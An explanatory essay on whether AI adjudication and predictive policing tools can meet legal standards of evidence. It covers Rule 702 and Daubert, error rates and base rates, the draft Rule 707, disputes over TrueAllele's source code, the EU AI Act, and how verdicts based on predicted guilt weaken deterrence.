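# Automated Judges and Police: Whether AI Adjudication Can Meet the Standard of Good Evidence, and Whose Incentives It Serves

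## What courts ask of evidence and where automated systems come in

Automated adjudication is the use of computer systems to decide legal disputes or questions of guilt, or to do part of the work of the people who decide them. Police forces use related software to choose whom officers should stop, search or investigate. Some of these systems are short point scales that a clerk could add up by hand. Others are large language models, AI systems trained on text that can read the filings in a case and write a decision. Lawyers' use of such tools has drawn much of the attention, but *JudgeGPT* (2026) describes courts using them too.

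The law of evidence already covers how courts decide whether to rely on a technical method, because litigants have been presenting blood and breath tests for most of a century. It separates several questions that everyday talk of "good evidence" combines.

### Admissibility, weight and standard of proof

Evidence is admissible if a court will allow it to be considered. In US federal courts, the judge decides this under Rule 104(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The evidence must be relevant, meaning that it makes some fact that matters to the case more or less probable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* explains, fairness and policy also lead the law to forbid many uses of hearsay (a statement made out of court, offered to prove that what it asserts is true) and of a defendant's past crimes, even though both may carry real information about guilt.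 Expert evidence must also satisfy Rule 702 and the Daubert test, which require sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied.

Weight is how much an admitted piece of evidence counts with whoever decides the facts, and it may count for nothing. The law course handout *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence* gives the example of an eyewitness whom the court allows to testify but the jury disbelieves entirely.

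The standard of proof is how sure the adjudicator (whoever, or whatever, decides the case) must be, given all the evidence together, before finding against someone. The U.S. Supreme Court described three such standards in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital against his will. An ordinary civil claim needs a preponderance of the evidence, which means it must be more likely true than not. A criminal conviction needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt. "Clear and convincing" evidence lies between them, and the Court required it for commitment. According to the Court, a standard of proof divides the risk of error. Two parties in a dispute over money share that risk about equally, while in a criminal trial society bears nearly all of it. The Court also conceded that nobody may ever know how much these standards affect actual decisions.

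Writers often express the standards of proof as probabilities, 0.5 for civil cases and a notional 0.9 or 0.95 for criminal ones, though courts have declined to fix a figure for reasonable doubt. Such numbers could come from comparing the expected harm of convicting with that of acquitting. Let P be the probability that the defendant is guilty, D₁ the harm of convicting an innocent person and D₂ the harm of acquitting a guilty one. Convicting does less expected harm when P × D₂ is greater than (1 − P) × D₁, which means that P must exceed 1 / (1 + D₂/D₁). The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, and about 0.91 if a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

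### Error rates, with 1,000 suspects

Suppose that police have 1,000 suspects, of whom 100 are guilty, and that a system flags some of them.

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of the group that is guilty before anyone looks at evidence, is 10%. The 90 innocent people flagged are false positives, out of 900 innocent people in total, so the false positive rate is 10%. The 20 guilty people missed are false negatives.

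The strength of the flag as evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a flag is for a guilty person than for an innocent one. Here it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a blood-type match, which has a likelihood ratio of 2 if half the suspect population has the type found at the scene, and 4 if a quarter has it. The flag is stronger evidence than either match, but most of the people flagged are still innocent, since only 80 of the 170 (47%) are guilty.

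This result follows from the base rate. Before the flag, the odds of guilt were 1 to 9. The flag multiplies those odds by 8, giving 8 to 9, which falls short even of the civil standard. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 171 to raise the probability of guilt for a suspect from this group to 0.95. If only 10 of the 1,000 had been guilty, a system with the same error rates would have flagged 8 guilty people and 99 innocent ones.

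Accuracy alone does not show any of this. The system classifies 890 people correctly, or 89%, but a system that never flagged anyone would score 90%. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) make the same point about predicting reoffending and prefer two other measures.

One is the AUC, the chance that the system ranks a random guilty person above a random innocent one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Many systems return a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a person counts as high risk. A lower cut-off catches more of the guilty but flags more of the innocent, so the choice depends on which error one minds more. The AUC can be calculated without choosing a cut-off. For the flag in the table it is 0.85, counting ties as half. It would still be 0.85 with only 10 guilty suspects in the group, so a system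 can have a respectable AUC even when nearly everyone it flags is innocent.

The other measure is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the system assigned each of the 170 flagged suspects a probability of 47%, it would be well calibrated for them. If it assigned them 80%, it would be badly calibrated, but the ranking, and therefore the AUC, would not change. An adjudicator applying a standard of proof needs calibration more than ranking.

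Scholars disagree about whether a well-calibrated probability could ever be enough by itself. In a well-known hypothetical, 25 prisoners are in a yard and 24 of them kill a guard while one refuses to join in. Prosecutors pick a prisoner at random and charge him, with no other evidence. The probability that he is guilty is 0.96, which is above the notional threshold for a criminal conviction. Lawyers and philosophers widely agree that the court must still acquit him, but they disagree about why. One proposal is that the statistic is insensitive to the truth about this prisoner, since it would be 24 in 25 whether or not he had joined the attack. The same objection applies to any system whose output rests on what other people in a defendant's group have done.

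### Evidence, advice and decision

A machine can be a source of evidence in a case. The program TrueAllele, for example, interprets samples that contain DNA from more than one person and reports how strongly a sample points to a suspect. *Machine Testimony* (Roth, 2017) argues that courts should treat such a program as a source whose credibility can be questioned, much as a witness's can. A program cannot forget or bear a grudge, but faulty design, input or operation can make its output false, ambiguous or wrongly reasoned, and competing expert systems have reached different conclusions about the same scientific evidence. Courts have often taken a simpler view. In one case, Google Earth had placed a labelled marker on a map, showing that officers arrested a man on the US side of the Mexican border. A federal appeals court declined to treat the marker as hearsay. The court reasoned that a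 mechanical process had produced the marker, so it was more like physical evidence than like a statement.

A machine can also advise the person who decides. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, combines nine factors into a risk score that estimates how likely the defendant is to be rearrested or to miss court. The judge can ignore the score. Rule 1101(d), reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Article XI. Miscellaneous Rules (Rules 1101-1103)*, exempts bail and sentencing from the federal evidence rules, except those on privilege. A score can therefore help keep someone in jail without passing the Rule 702 test that an expert witness would face at trial.

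Finally, a machine can decide, by issuing a judgment or by drafting one for a human to sign. In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, Buckland, a British politician and part-time judge, classes most existing judicial uses of AI as aids. The paper's example of full automation comes from Estonia, where, according to a 2019 press report, the justice ministry was still only studying the idea of a "robot judge" for small claims under €7,000.

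Police use of automated systems spans these roles. In a panel discussion published as Judicature International's *Artificial Justice* (2022), the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt distinguished the evidence needed to convict someone from the much thinner "evidence" needed to suspect them. A prediction that would never support a conviction may still lead to a search or an investigation, and if prosecutors never file a charge, a judge may never rule on the prediction.

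### Whether to test an adjudicator as courts test evidence

The law of evidence controls what reaches the adjudicator but barely addresses the adjudicator's own reliability. Rule 605, as printed in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, bars the presiding judge from testifying at the trial, which keeps judging and giving evidence apart. Nobody asks a human judge for a false positive rate, though the available research suggests it might be uncomfortably high. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments in which judges and jurors showed anchoring (being pulled towards an arbitrary number), hindsight bias and neglect of base rates. Buckland cites two American judges, one of whom granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and the other to 88%. Why, then, should a machine that replaces a judge have to meet a reliability standard that judges do not?

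A machine can be tested on the same case many times. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* had language models act as jurors in sexual assault cases, varying the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations and the delay in reporting. The study collected 2,304 responses across 24 versions of the facts, an average of 96 per version. A human jury could not hear the same trial 96 times without remembering the earlier ones. A program installed in 200 courts would also make the same mistake in all of them, whereas the odd habits of 200 different judges would tend to average out.

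A machine cannot be cross-examined. Roth, in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, argues that the rules give litigants too little chance to challenge sources whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose. As a substitute, the opposing side could rerun a program with different inputs, as a lawyer puts hypothetical cases to an expert. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), a party may also compensate for machine-learning output that cannot be explained by showing how developers trained the system and that its error rate is low, for instance through validation studies. The committee was writing about evidence, not judges, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as close to shelving even that project, draft Rule 707 on machine output.

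One objection to all this is that a court's judgment is an order, not a report of fact, and somebody has to answer for it. Chakravarti, in *AI is showing up in court cases* (2026), holds that only a human jury can grapple with the moral weight of finding a person guilty. If that is right, no error rate, however low, would qualify a machine for the job. A more practical objection is that legal systems already have their own checks on adjudicators in the form of written reasons and appeal.

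The practical objection is the weaker of the two. Appeals are heard one case at a time, usually when the losing side has the money and the will to pursue them. They can catch a misread statute but are badly suited to revealing that a system flags one innocent person in ten, because each of the 90 people in the table would look like an isolated complaint. The objection from authority is harder to dismiss, especially for questions such as how severe a sentence should be, which are largely matters of judgment that someone must take responsibility for. But whether the defendant was in the room is a question of fact, and an adjudicator's authority does not make up for an unknown error rate on such questions. The comparison with expert evidence therefore seems fair for findings of fact.

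### The missing ground truth

Measuring an error rate requires ground truth, the fact that a decision is meant to get right. In the table, 100 suspects were guilty by assumption, but real courts have no list of the guilty and hold trials to find out. Scoring a machine against past verdicts therefore measures its agreement with earlier adjudicators, including their mistakes. Similarly, repeated runs of the simulated jurors show how consistent a model is and which facts change its verdicts, but not whether those verdicts are correct. *Machine Learning and Deterrence* (Chen and Sigstad, 2022) openly assumes the problem away by supposing a large stock of past cases in which guilt was perfectly determined.

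Researchers on bail and sentencing use proxies instead, typically rearrest or a new conviction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that many crimes go unreported and that recorded crime varies with police resources. A person in a heavily patrolled district is more likely to be rearrested than someone elsewhere who behaves the same way. Missed court dates are a better outcome measure because they depend much less on where police patrol.

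Decisions also determine which outcomes can be observed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. For example, nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released. In the table's example, if police investigate only the 170 flagged suspects, they find 80 guilty people and never learn of the other 20, so the system appears from their records to have missed no one.

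For the legal correctness of an opinion, or the right sum in damages, it is not even clear what one would measure.

### Three questions, and two senses of incentive alignment

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish three questions a study might try to answer: whether the tool predicts the outcome it is meant to predict, whether it predicts better than unaided humans, and whether humans decide better when they have it.

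Their framework also shows why the answers to these questions can differ. The machine works from recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge has those facts too and may notice things that no database holds, such as remorse, but can also be swayed by fatigue, demeanour or vivid details. A judge can therefore know more than the machine and still predict worse. A tool may predict well without outperforming judges, or outperform them but change nothing because they disregard it. The review compares this sequence to the stages of drug testing, where a compound that looks safe in early trials has not yet been shown to work better than current treatment or improve patients' health. The framework was built for risk assessment, where the predicted outcome, such as a missed court date, either happens or doesn't. It applies less easily to a machine that decides guilt or questions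 of law.

A system can be accurate at the wrong task, so incentives matter as well as accuracy. Incentive alignment is the match between what a system or its operator is rewarded for and what the law is meant to achieve. In the Judicature International discussion, Hildebrandt invoked the Goodhart effect, in which a measure stops being a good one once people use it as a target. A policing tool rewarded for arrests, for example, will favour places where arrests are easy to make, even if crime does more harm elsewhere. Incentive alignment also has a second sense, which concerns the people being judged. Chen and Sigstad show that verdicts based on predicted guilt can weaken people's reason to obey the law, even when such verdicts minimise judicial errors.

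## Legal tests of reliability applied to machine output

Under Rule 702, a judge asks whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear, not whether it is better than the alternatives. The party offering the expert must show that the method is more likely than not to meet that standard. Many American courts used to leave doubts about reliability to the jury, which would decide how much weight to give the evidence. A 2023 amendment therefore put the burden into the text of the rule, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges, lawyers and officials that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. English law, by contrast, presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

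Rule 702 requires that expert testimony (a) help whoever decides the facts, (b) rest on sufficient facts or data, (c) come from reliable principles and methods, and (d) reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. To assess (c), judges use factors the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993): whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, what standards control its operation, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. Some state courts still follow the older Frye standard, which requires only general acceptance.

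Courts regularly apply a test of this kind to DNA software such as TrueAllele. They mostly do not apply it to risk scores, because the evidence rules do not govern bail and sentencing. The test also does not cover a language model that drafts a verdict, because the model is not evidence. We can still ask whether risk scores and language models would pass it.

### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors, one by one

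A DNA program easily meets the requirement to help the trier of fact, because no juror can work out unaided whose DNA is in a stain that several people have touched. A risk score can show a judge how often people with similar records were rearrested, which few judges could estimate from memory. A language model that returns a verdict fails this requirement because federal judges usually exclude expert testimony that merely tells jurors what result to reach. Rule 704(b) also forbids an expert in a criminal trial to say whether the defendant had the mental state that the charge requires, so a machine judge would be giving opinions that an expert may not. But these limits concern who decides what at a trial and have little to do with reliability, so they count against calling the model as a witness more than against using it as an adjudicator.

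The next requirement is sufficient facts or data. A DNA program uses measurements from the sample, and a tiny or degraded sample may not yield enough of them. COMPAS, a commercial risk score, uses a defendant's criminal history and answers to a questionnaire. These may be enough to estimate how often a group reoffends, but they contain little information about what a particular defendant will do. A language model can process the whole case file, but outsiders seldom know what texts it was trained on. A draft note by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules would have judges consider whether an AI system's training data represent the population involved in the case, which a court that rents a commercial model could rarely determine.

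The DNA program is strongest on testing. A laboratory can mix samples from three known volunteers, run the program and check its answer against the true contributors. Testers of a risk score have to wait to see whom the police rearrest or who misses court, and they inherit all the problems of proxy measures and selective labels. Testers of a language-model judge can rerun a case at will, but to create a guilty defendant they have to write a fictional case, which contains only the facts its author thought to include.

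The error rate of a DNA program is an awkward notion, because the program reports a likelihood ratio instead of a yes or no, and the ratio may run into the millions. There is a way to check such figures. For a given stain, let g stand for a DNA profile that a suspect might have. If the program is calibrated, the ratio it reports for g is how common g is among people who could have left that stain, weighted by how well each explains it, divided by how common g is among people who had nothing to do with it. Now average the ratio over the people who had nothing to do with it:

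Σ P(g | not a contributor) × [P(g | contributor) / P(g | not a contributor)] = Σ P(g | contributor) = 1

Since the average ratio for non-contributors is 1, at most one in a million of them can receive a ratio of a million or more. Any more would push the average above 1. A tester can check this by comparing the stain with several million real or simulated profiles of non-contributors and counting how many score that high. A validation study with a few hundred comparisons cannot confirm a ratio that large, however well the program does. Comparing profiles also doesn't detect mistakes made outside the program, such as a laboratory worker swapping two tubes, which are probably far more frequent than one in a million.

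A risk score has no false positive rate until somebody chooses a cut-off. For a language-model judge, running the same case repeatedly gives a minimum error rate, even if nobody knows the right answer. Suppose the model is asked whether the defendant was in the room, and it answers yes in 30 of 100 runs and no in the other 70. One of those answers is wrong, so the model erred in at least 30% of the runs. If all 100 runs agreed, the minimum would be zero, but the model could still be wrong every time.

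Peer review and general acceptance rely on other scientists' opinions of a method, so their value depends on how independent those scientists are. TrueAllele's developer wrote most of the published literature on it, while many outside researchers have studied risk scores. Language models change too fast for these factors to work well, because a favourable article about last year's model is weak evidence about the one a court is using now. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) point out in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that a developer may update or withdraw a model, after which nobody can examine the version that caused the dispute.

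Standards controlling a method's operation limit what its users may vary. A DNA laboratory can write a protocol for its analysts' choices, such as how many contributors to assume. A points-based score like the PSA leaves almost nothing to choose, so two clerks with the same file should reach the same total. Language models are the hardest to control, because slightly rewording the instructions can change the answer, and even identical instructions can produce different answers. A court could fix the version, instructions and settings, and keep every output. Under the committee's draft note, judges would consider what records an AI system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce its output. Operating standards are probably the Daubert factor that a court could most easily satisfy for a language model, because they require only money and discipline.

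The last requirement, reliable application to the case, is hard for every kind of system to meet. A DNA program that performs well on clean two-person mixtures may do badly on a smear left by four people. A risk score that predicts well in one state may predict badly in another where police make arrests for different things. Cen and colleagues cite substantial research in which machine-learning systems performed differently once their inputs changed, and they conclude that old validation studies are often a poor substitute for a test on the facts at hand. A language model can write out reasons for its decision, but a fluent explanation does not prove that the model reached the decision that way. A better check is to change one fact and run the case again. If changing only the defendant's race changes the verdict, the application was unreliable, whatever reasons the model gave.

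### The attempt to write a rule for machines

Rule 702 governs witnesses, not machines, though a judge can examine an expert's reliance on an AI system. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules worried about output presented without an expert, for instance by a technician who ran a facial recognition program but doesn't know how it works. In the abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it. The article's title indicates that Bellin looks to the hearsay rule for a solution. The committee thought hearsay law a poor fit because its remedy for a doubtful statement is cross-examination, which a machine can't undergo.

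In November 2024, the committee agreed to develop a rule that would hold AI-generated information to the standards for expert witnesses, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024). The resulting proposal, Rule 707, went out for public comment in August 2025. Under its terms, as summarized in the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to satisfy Rule 702(a) to (d) if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a witness. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments, which another firm's commentary, Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom*, took to mean that the rule was aimed at complex output whose reliability is not self-evident. The exemption would surely have covered a thermometer, but it is much harder to say whether it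 would have covered a breath tester.

The committee held two hearings and received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Much of the criticism concerned the term "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) observed that, taken literally, it would cover any computer printout. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony already deal with sophisticated computer analysis. In a hearing packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness asked for standards written for machines rather than translated from "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses". The committee's reporter, who prepares its drafts, replied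 that the same software would then face one standard when an expert presented it and another when no expert did.

Opinions also differed on whether the problem exists yet. The Department of Justice said that it had not materialised and that trial judges could already demand an expert under their general powers to manage a trial. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said it was already happening, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, agreed and gave the committee an example involving Cellebrite, a tool that extracts data from phones. An expert may be unnecessary if police only copy the phone, but if they then run an AI tool on the copy to infer the owner's key contacts, that inference is the sort of opinion an expert would normally have to defend.

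The Washington Legal Foundation applauded the rule's goals but argued that its text would encourage unreliable evidence. Other opponents feared that it would let lawyers introduce AI output without a supporting expert. A lawyer who could meet the test with paperwork might avoid both paying an expert and having the machine's output tested by cross-examination. Andrea Roth, a legal scholar who has argued that programs should be treated as sources whose credibility can be questioned, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. A judge can today admit Cellebrite's analytical conclusions through a lay witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

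Roth's reply seems right about the law as it stands. The Justice Department's own position was that judges *may* ask for an expert, which leaves the matter to each judge. But even if the rule permits nothing new, an official route to admission might well attract lawyers who would not have tried otherwise. The committee redrafted the rule in response to this worry. The revised version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, with other proof accepted only in exceptional circumstances, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. It also required advance notice to the other side, dropped the exception for simple instruments, and exempted facts so well established that a court can take them as given, such as distances on Google Maps. It replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", as defined in a 2020 statute.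 Read literally, that definition still covers any machine-based system that makes predictions for human purposes, which could include software that adds up nine risk factors.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to put the revised rule before technical experts and practising lawyers in the autumn, together with a draft rule on deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images), rather than send it out for comment. Rule 707 was on the agenda when the Standing Committee, the body above the committee, met on 3 and 4 June, but only for information, not for a vote.

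The discussion with experts was set for 15 October 2026. The committee could not have adopted the rule then, because it had already agreed that the revised text would need a new round of public comment. Accounts of the project since then differ. Bellin's abstract, posted the same day, treats the federal proposal as having failed to survive public comment. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), published a day later, describes judges as still considering changes to the evidence rules. Law360 takes a middle position, reporting that officials were close to shelving the project. The committee's chair had calculated in May that even a rule published in the summer of 2026 would not take effect until December 2028. Because no rule was published that summer, a federal rule on AI evidence is unlikely to take effect before December 2029.

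Rule 707 would have applied only to evidence at trial. A defendant challenging a risk score at sentencing has to rely on the constitutional right to due process.

### What defendants may see

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that rated Loomis a high risk. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued, among other things, that due process guarantees a sentence based on accurate information, and that nobody could check the score's accuracy because its formula was a trade secret.

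In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the use of COMPAS risk scores in sentencing. According to Cen and colleagues, the court reasoned that Loomis could see and dispute the scores and could check the inputs, which came from his criminal record and questionnaire answers. It added that earlier validation studies had found COMPAS reasonably accurate, which researchers still dispute. But the court ruled that the scores must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required any report that includes them to warn in writing that the method is proprietary, that the scores rest on group data, that no study had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that the developer needs to readjust the scale as populations change.

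In the terms of Rule 702, Loomis could check the facts and data but not the method or its application to his case. By checking the inputs, he could find a wrongly recorded conviction, but not whether the formula gave too much weight to a correctly recorded one. In its warning about Wisconsin's population, the court came close to conceding that nobody had shown the scores to be reliable for defendants like him.

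The disputes over TrueAllele concerned access to its source code. Martell Chubbs, whom California prosecutors had charged with murder, asked for the code before a hearing on whether the method was reliable, and the trial judge ordered disclosure. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), the Court of Appeal sided with the prosecution. It noted that the defence's own expert had shown a good understanding of TrueAllele's methodology and that patents and published articles described it, and inferred that the defence did not need the code. The court also relied on testimony and validation studies that came largely from Mark Perlin, TrueAllele's developer, who had a financial interest in the program and was testifying for the prosecution.

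Cen and colleagues object that a description of a method fits many different programs. Two teams following the same article could discard different data or set different thresholds, and the mistake that matters may lie in one of those decisions.

A New Jersey appeals court accepted an argument of this kind in *State v. Pickett* (2021). Corey Pickett, another defendant facing TrueAllele evidence, wanted defence experts to review the source code independently. Pickett's lawyers pointed to FST, a different DNA program built on the same general method. Outsiders who read FST's code found that it left out certain locations on the genome that carried little information, and that this overstated the likelihood of guilt. Nobody could have learned of the omission from the documentation. The court ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code. It also noted that Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed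 validation studies before it, and that the seventh acknowledged Perlin's professional involvement. Using a developer's studies to deny outsiders the means of checking them would be circular.

The outcome in *Pickett* depended partly on luck. The defence could cite FST's hidden flaw only because a federal judge in New York had ordered the release of that program's code in an unrelated prosecution in 2016. A defendant usually has no such example, and cannot show that the code contains an error without first seeing it. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof". They identified 24 proceedings in which a party had contested access to TrueAllele's source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21.

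| Standard for scientific evidence | Disclosure refused | Disclosure ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Frye (state courts) | 12 | 1 |
| Harper (Georgia, similar to Frye) | 4 | 0 |
| Spencer (Virginia, a hybrid) | 2 | 1 |
| Daubert (state courts) | 3 | 0 |
| Daubert (federal courts) | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 3 |

Cen and colleagues conclude that applying Daubert makes little difference to whether courts open a program to scrutiny, even though one would expect the standard to favour scrutiny, since it lists testing and error rates and treats general acceptance as only one factor among several. They cite *State v. Simmer* (2019), in which the Nebraska Supreme Court applied Daubert and still declined to require independent testing of the code. The case supports their conclusion, but four Daubert proceedings are too few to settle the question. The courts probably also influenced one another, so the 21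 refusals are not independent judgments. Defendants may find more use in the paper's observation that all three disclosure orders are among the more recent decisions, and that in each case the defence had pointed to errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software.

TrueAllele may still be accurate, since withholding its code does not change its error rate, and most defendants care less about the code than about whether the program is wrong about them. Cen and colleagues argue that different kinds of access can often substitute for one another. A developer who will not release the code might let the defence's expert run the program under supervision, or hand over internal test results and usage logs. In the procedure they propose, a judge would first ask whether one side controls information the other needs, and would then compare the request with the least access that would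 let the challenger establish the claim. In their example of a rejected job applicant, it might be enough to query the screening system, learn how the employer used it and perhaps see a sample of anonymised applications, but a demand for the complete source code would probably fail.

Outside testing can replace a review of the source code if the question is how often a program errs on cases like the one in dispute. The testers need the same version that produced the evidence, with the same settings, and enough money to run enough tests. They must also be able to choose their own inputs, including ones the developer would not have chosen, and be free to report bad results.

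The number of tests needed depends on how rare the fault is. If a bug affects one sample in 1,000, then 500 randomly chosen tests have about a 61% chance of missing it (0.999^500). It takes around 3,000 tests to reduce that chance to 5%. A reviewer who reads the code might spot the bug in an afternoon and could then design a test that triggers it every time. Testing and reading the code therefore complement each other for a DNA program, and because a rare fault can help convict somebody of murder, the case for disclosing the code under a confidentiality order is strong. A language model's behaviour, by contrast, comes mostly from billions of numerical weights that no reviewer can read as instructions. Access to run the exact model many times, together with a record of the instructions the court gave it, would be far more useful than its code.

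Sometimes a court never reaches the question of what kind of access to order. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), applicants for a study permit challenged an immigration officer's refusal, made with the help of Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays applicants' details and offers ready-made reasons for refusal. They argued that the tool had constrained the officer's judgment. The government described Chinook as a way of organising information, and the Federal Court accepted that description without seeing the tool at work. It ordered no disclosure. The spreadsheets no longer existed because the department deleted them every day, which the court said might not be the best practice. Cen and colleagues report the same defence in several American cases about private companies. An agency that calls its system an aid and has a person sign the decision may therefore avoid having to prove that the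 system works.

### Duties before use in the European Union

American courts examine a system, if at all, only after it has affected someone who can afford to object. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts duties on developers before they sell or supply systems for high-risk uses. These uses include helping judges to research and interpret the facts and the law or to apply the law to a case. They also include several police uses, such as assessing the reliability of evidence and estimating someone's risk of offending. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

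Many of these duties resemble items on the Daubert list. A developer must manage known risks, use sufficiently representative training data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and allow for human oversight. It must also state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how it measured this. The developer of COMPAS would have to address the missing Wisconsin study in advance, instead of leaving a judge to read a caution about it at sentencing.

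The Act also has weaknesses. Developers of most police and judicial systems assess their own compliance, so the conflict of interest that troubled the court in *Pickett* remains. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people. A developer therefore has a reason to describe its product as an organising tool, much as the Canadian government described Chinook.

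The Act lets a public regulator demand the source code of a high-risk system if it needs the code to judge compliance, but only after testing and documentation have proved insufficient. Most of the defendants in the TrueAllele cases failed to obtain such access, and the Act gives defendants no equivalent right. A defendant can at most ask the authority that used the system to explain what part the system played in the decision.

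## How verdicts by prediction change people's reasons to obey the law

Rule 702 and the EU's AI Act both concern whether a system gets its answers right. Courts also exist to discourage people from breaking the law, which depends on how much offending raises a person's chance of punishment. Chen and Sigstad work out how verdicts based on predicted guilt can remove that added risk, even if a program estimates every probability perfectly.

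### The model

Chen and Sigstad divide what a court might know about a person into evidence and fixed characteristics. Evidence is information that the act itself may cause, such as a fingerprint on a till. Fixed characteristics, such as age or neighbourhood, are the same whether or not the person commits the act. Everyone in the model stands to gain something from offending, some people more than others, and everyone faces the court's judgment whether they offended or not. A person offends if

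gain > (expected punishment if guilty) − (expected punishment if innocent)

The last term accounts for the fact that courts sometimes punish innocent people. Suppose the penalty is equivalent to losing 100, and the court convicts 60% of the guilty and 3% of the innocent. An offender can expect to lose 60 and a law-abiding person 3, so offending raises the expected loss by 57. That is enough to deter someone who would gain 40 from the offence, but not someone who would gain 70.

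A program deciding the cases would calculate each person's probability of guilt from both the evidence and the fixed characteristics, and convict if that probability exceeded a threshold k. Chen and Sigstad prove that no other rule can both convict a smaller share of the innocent and acquit a smaller share of the guilty. This holds for any k, including 0.91, the threshold that follows from treating a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

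The trouble comes from the offence rate. Let a be the share of a group who offend, so that a member's odds of guilt before any evidence are a/(1 − a). The program convicts when those odds, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, exceed k/(1 − k), which means that

likelihood ratio > (1 − a)/a × k/(1 − k)

The program therefore needs overwhelming evidence to convict someone from a group that rarely offends, but very little to convict someone from a group that usually does.

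Suppose strong evidence is found against 60% of the guilty and 3% of the innocent, a likelihood ratio of 20. Its absence points mildly towards innocence, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.41 (40% to 97%). The table applies the rule, with k = 0.91, to three groups of 10,000 people.

| | 1% offend | 50% offend | 97% offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio needed to convict | about 1,000 | 10.1 | 0.31 |
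| Share of the guilty convicted | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Share of the innocent convicted | 0% | 3% | 100% |
| Risk of punishment added by offending | 0 points | 57 points | 0 points |
| Innocent people convicted | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 100 | 2,000 | 0 |

In the 1% group, even strong evidence falls far short of the required ratio, so the program convicts nobody. In the 97% group, it convicts everybody, including people whose evidence favours innocence, because their probability of guilt is still 93%. Offending raises the risk of punishment only for the middle group, so even a tenfold penalty would not deter the other two.

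Across the three groups, the program convicts 450 innocent people and acquits 2,100 guilty ones. A court that ignored the groups and convicted only on strong evidence would convict 456 innocent people and acquit 5,920 guilty ones. The program would therefore show fewer errors of both types in a validation study of the kind that judges look for under Rule 702, and its probabilities are perfectly calibrated by assumption. But the program gives two of the three groups no reason to obey the law, and neither error rates nor calibration would reveal this.

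Two years earlier, Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, starting from the dispute over whether risk scores such as COMPAS treat racial groups fairly. They define the disincentive to commit a crime as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (the 57 points in the table) and look for the rule that minimises crime. That rule convicts whenever the evidence is more probable for a guilty person than for an innocent one, whatever the person's group. Since every group faces the same evidential threshold, every group has the same false positive and false negative rates. A common threshold on the probability of guilt does not equalise these rates, because that probability depends partly on the group's offence rate, which no member of the group can control.

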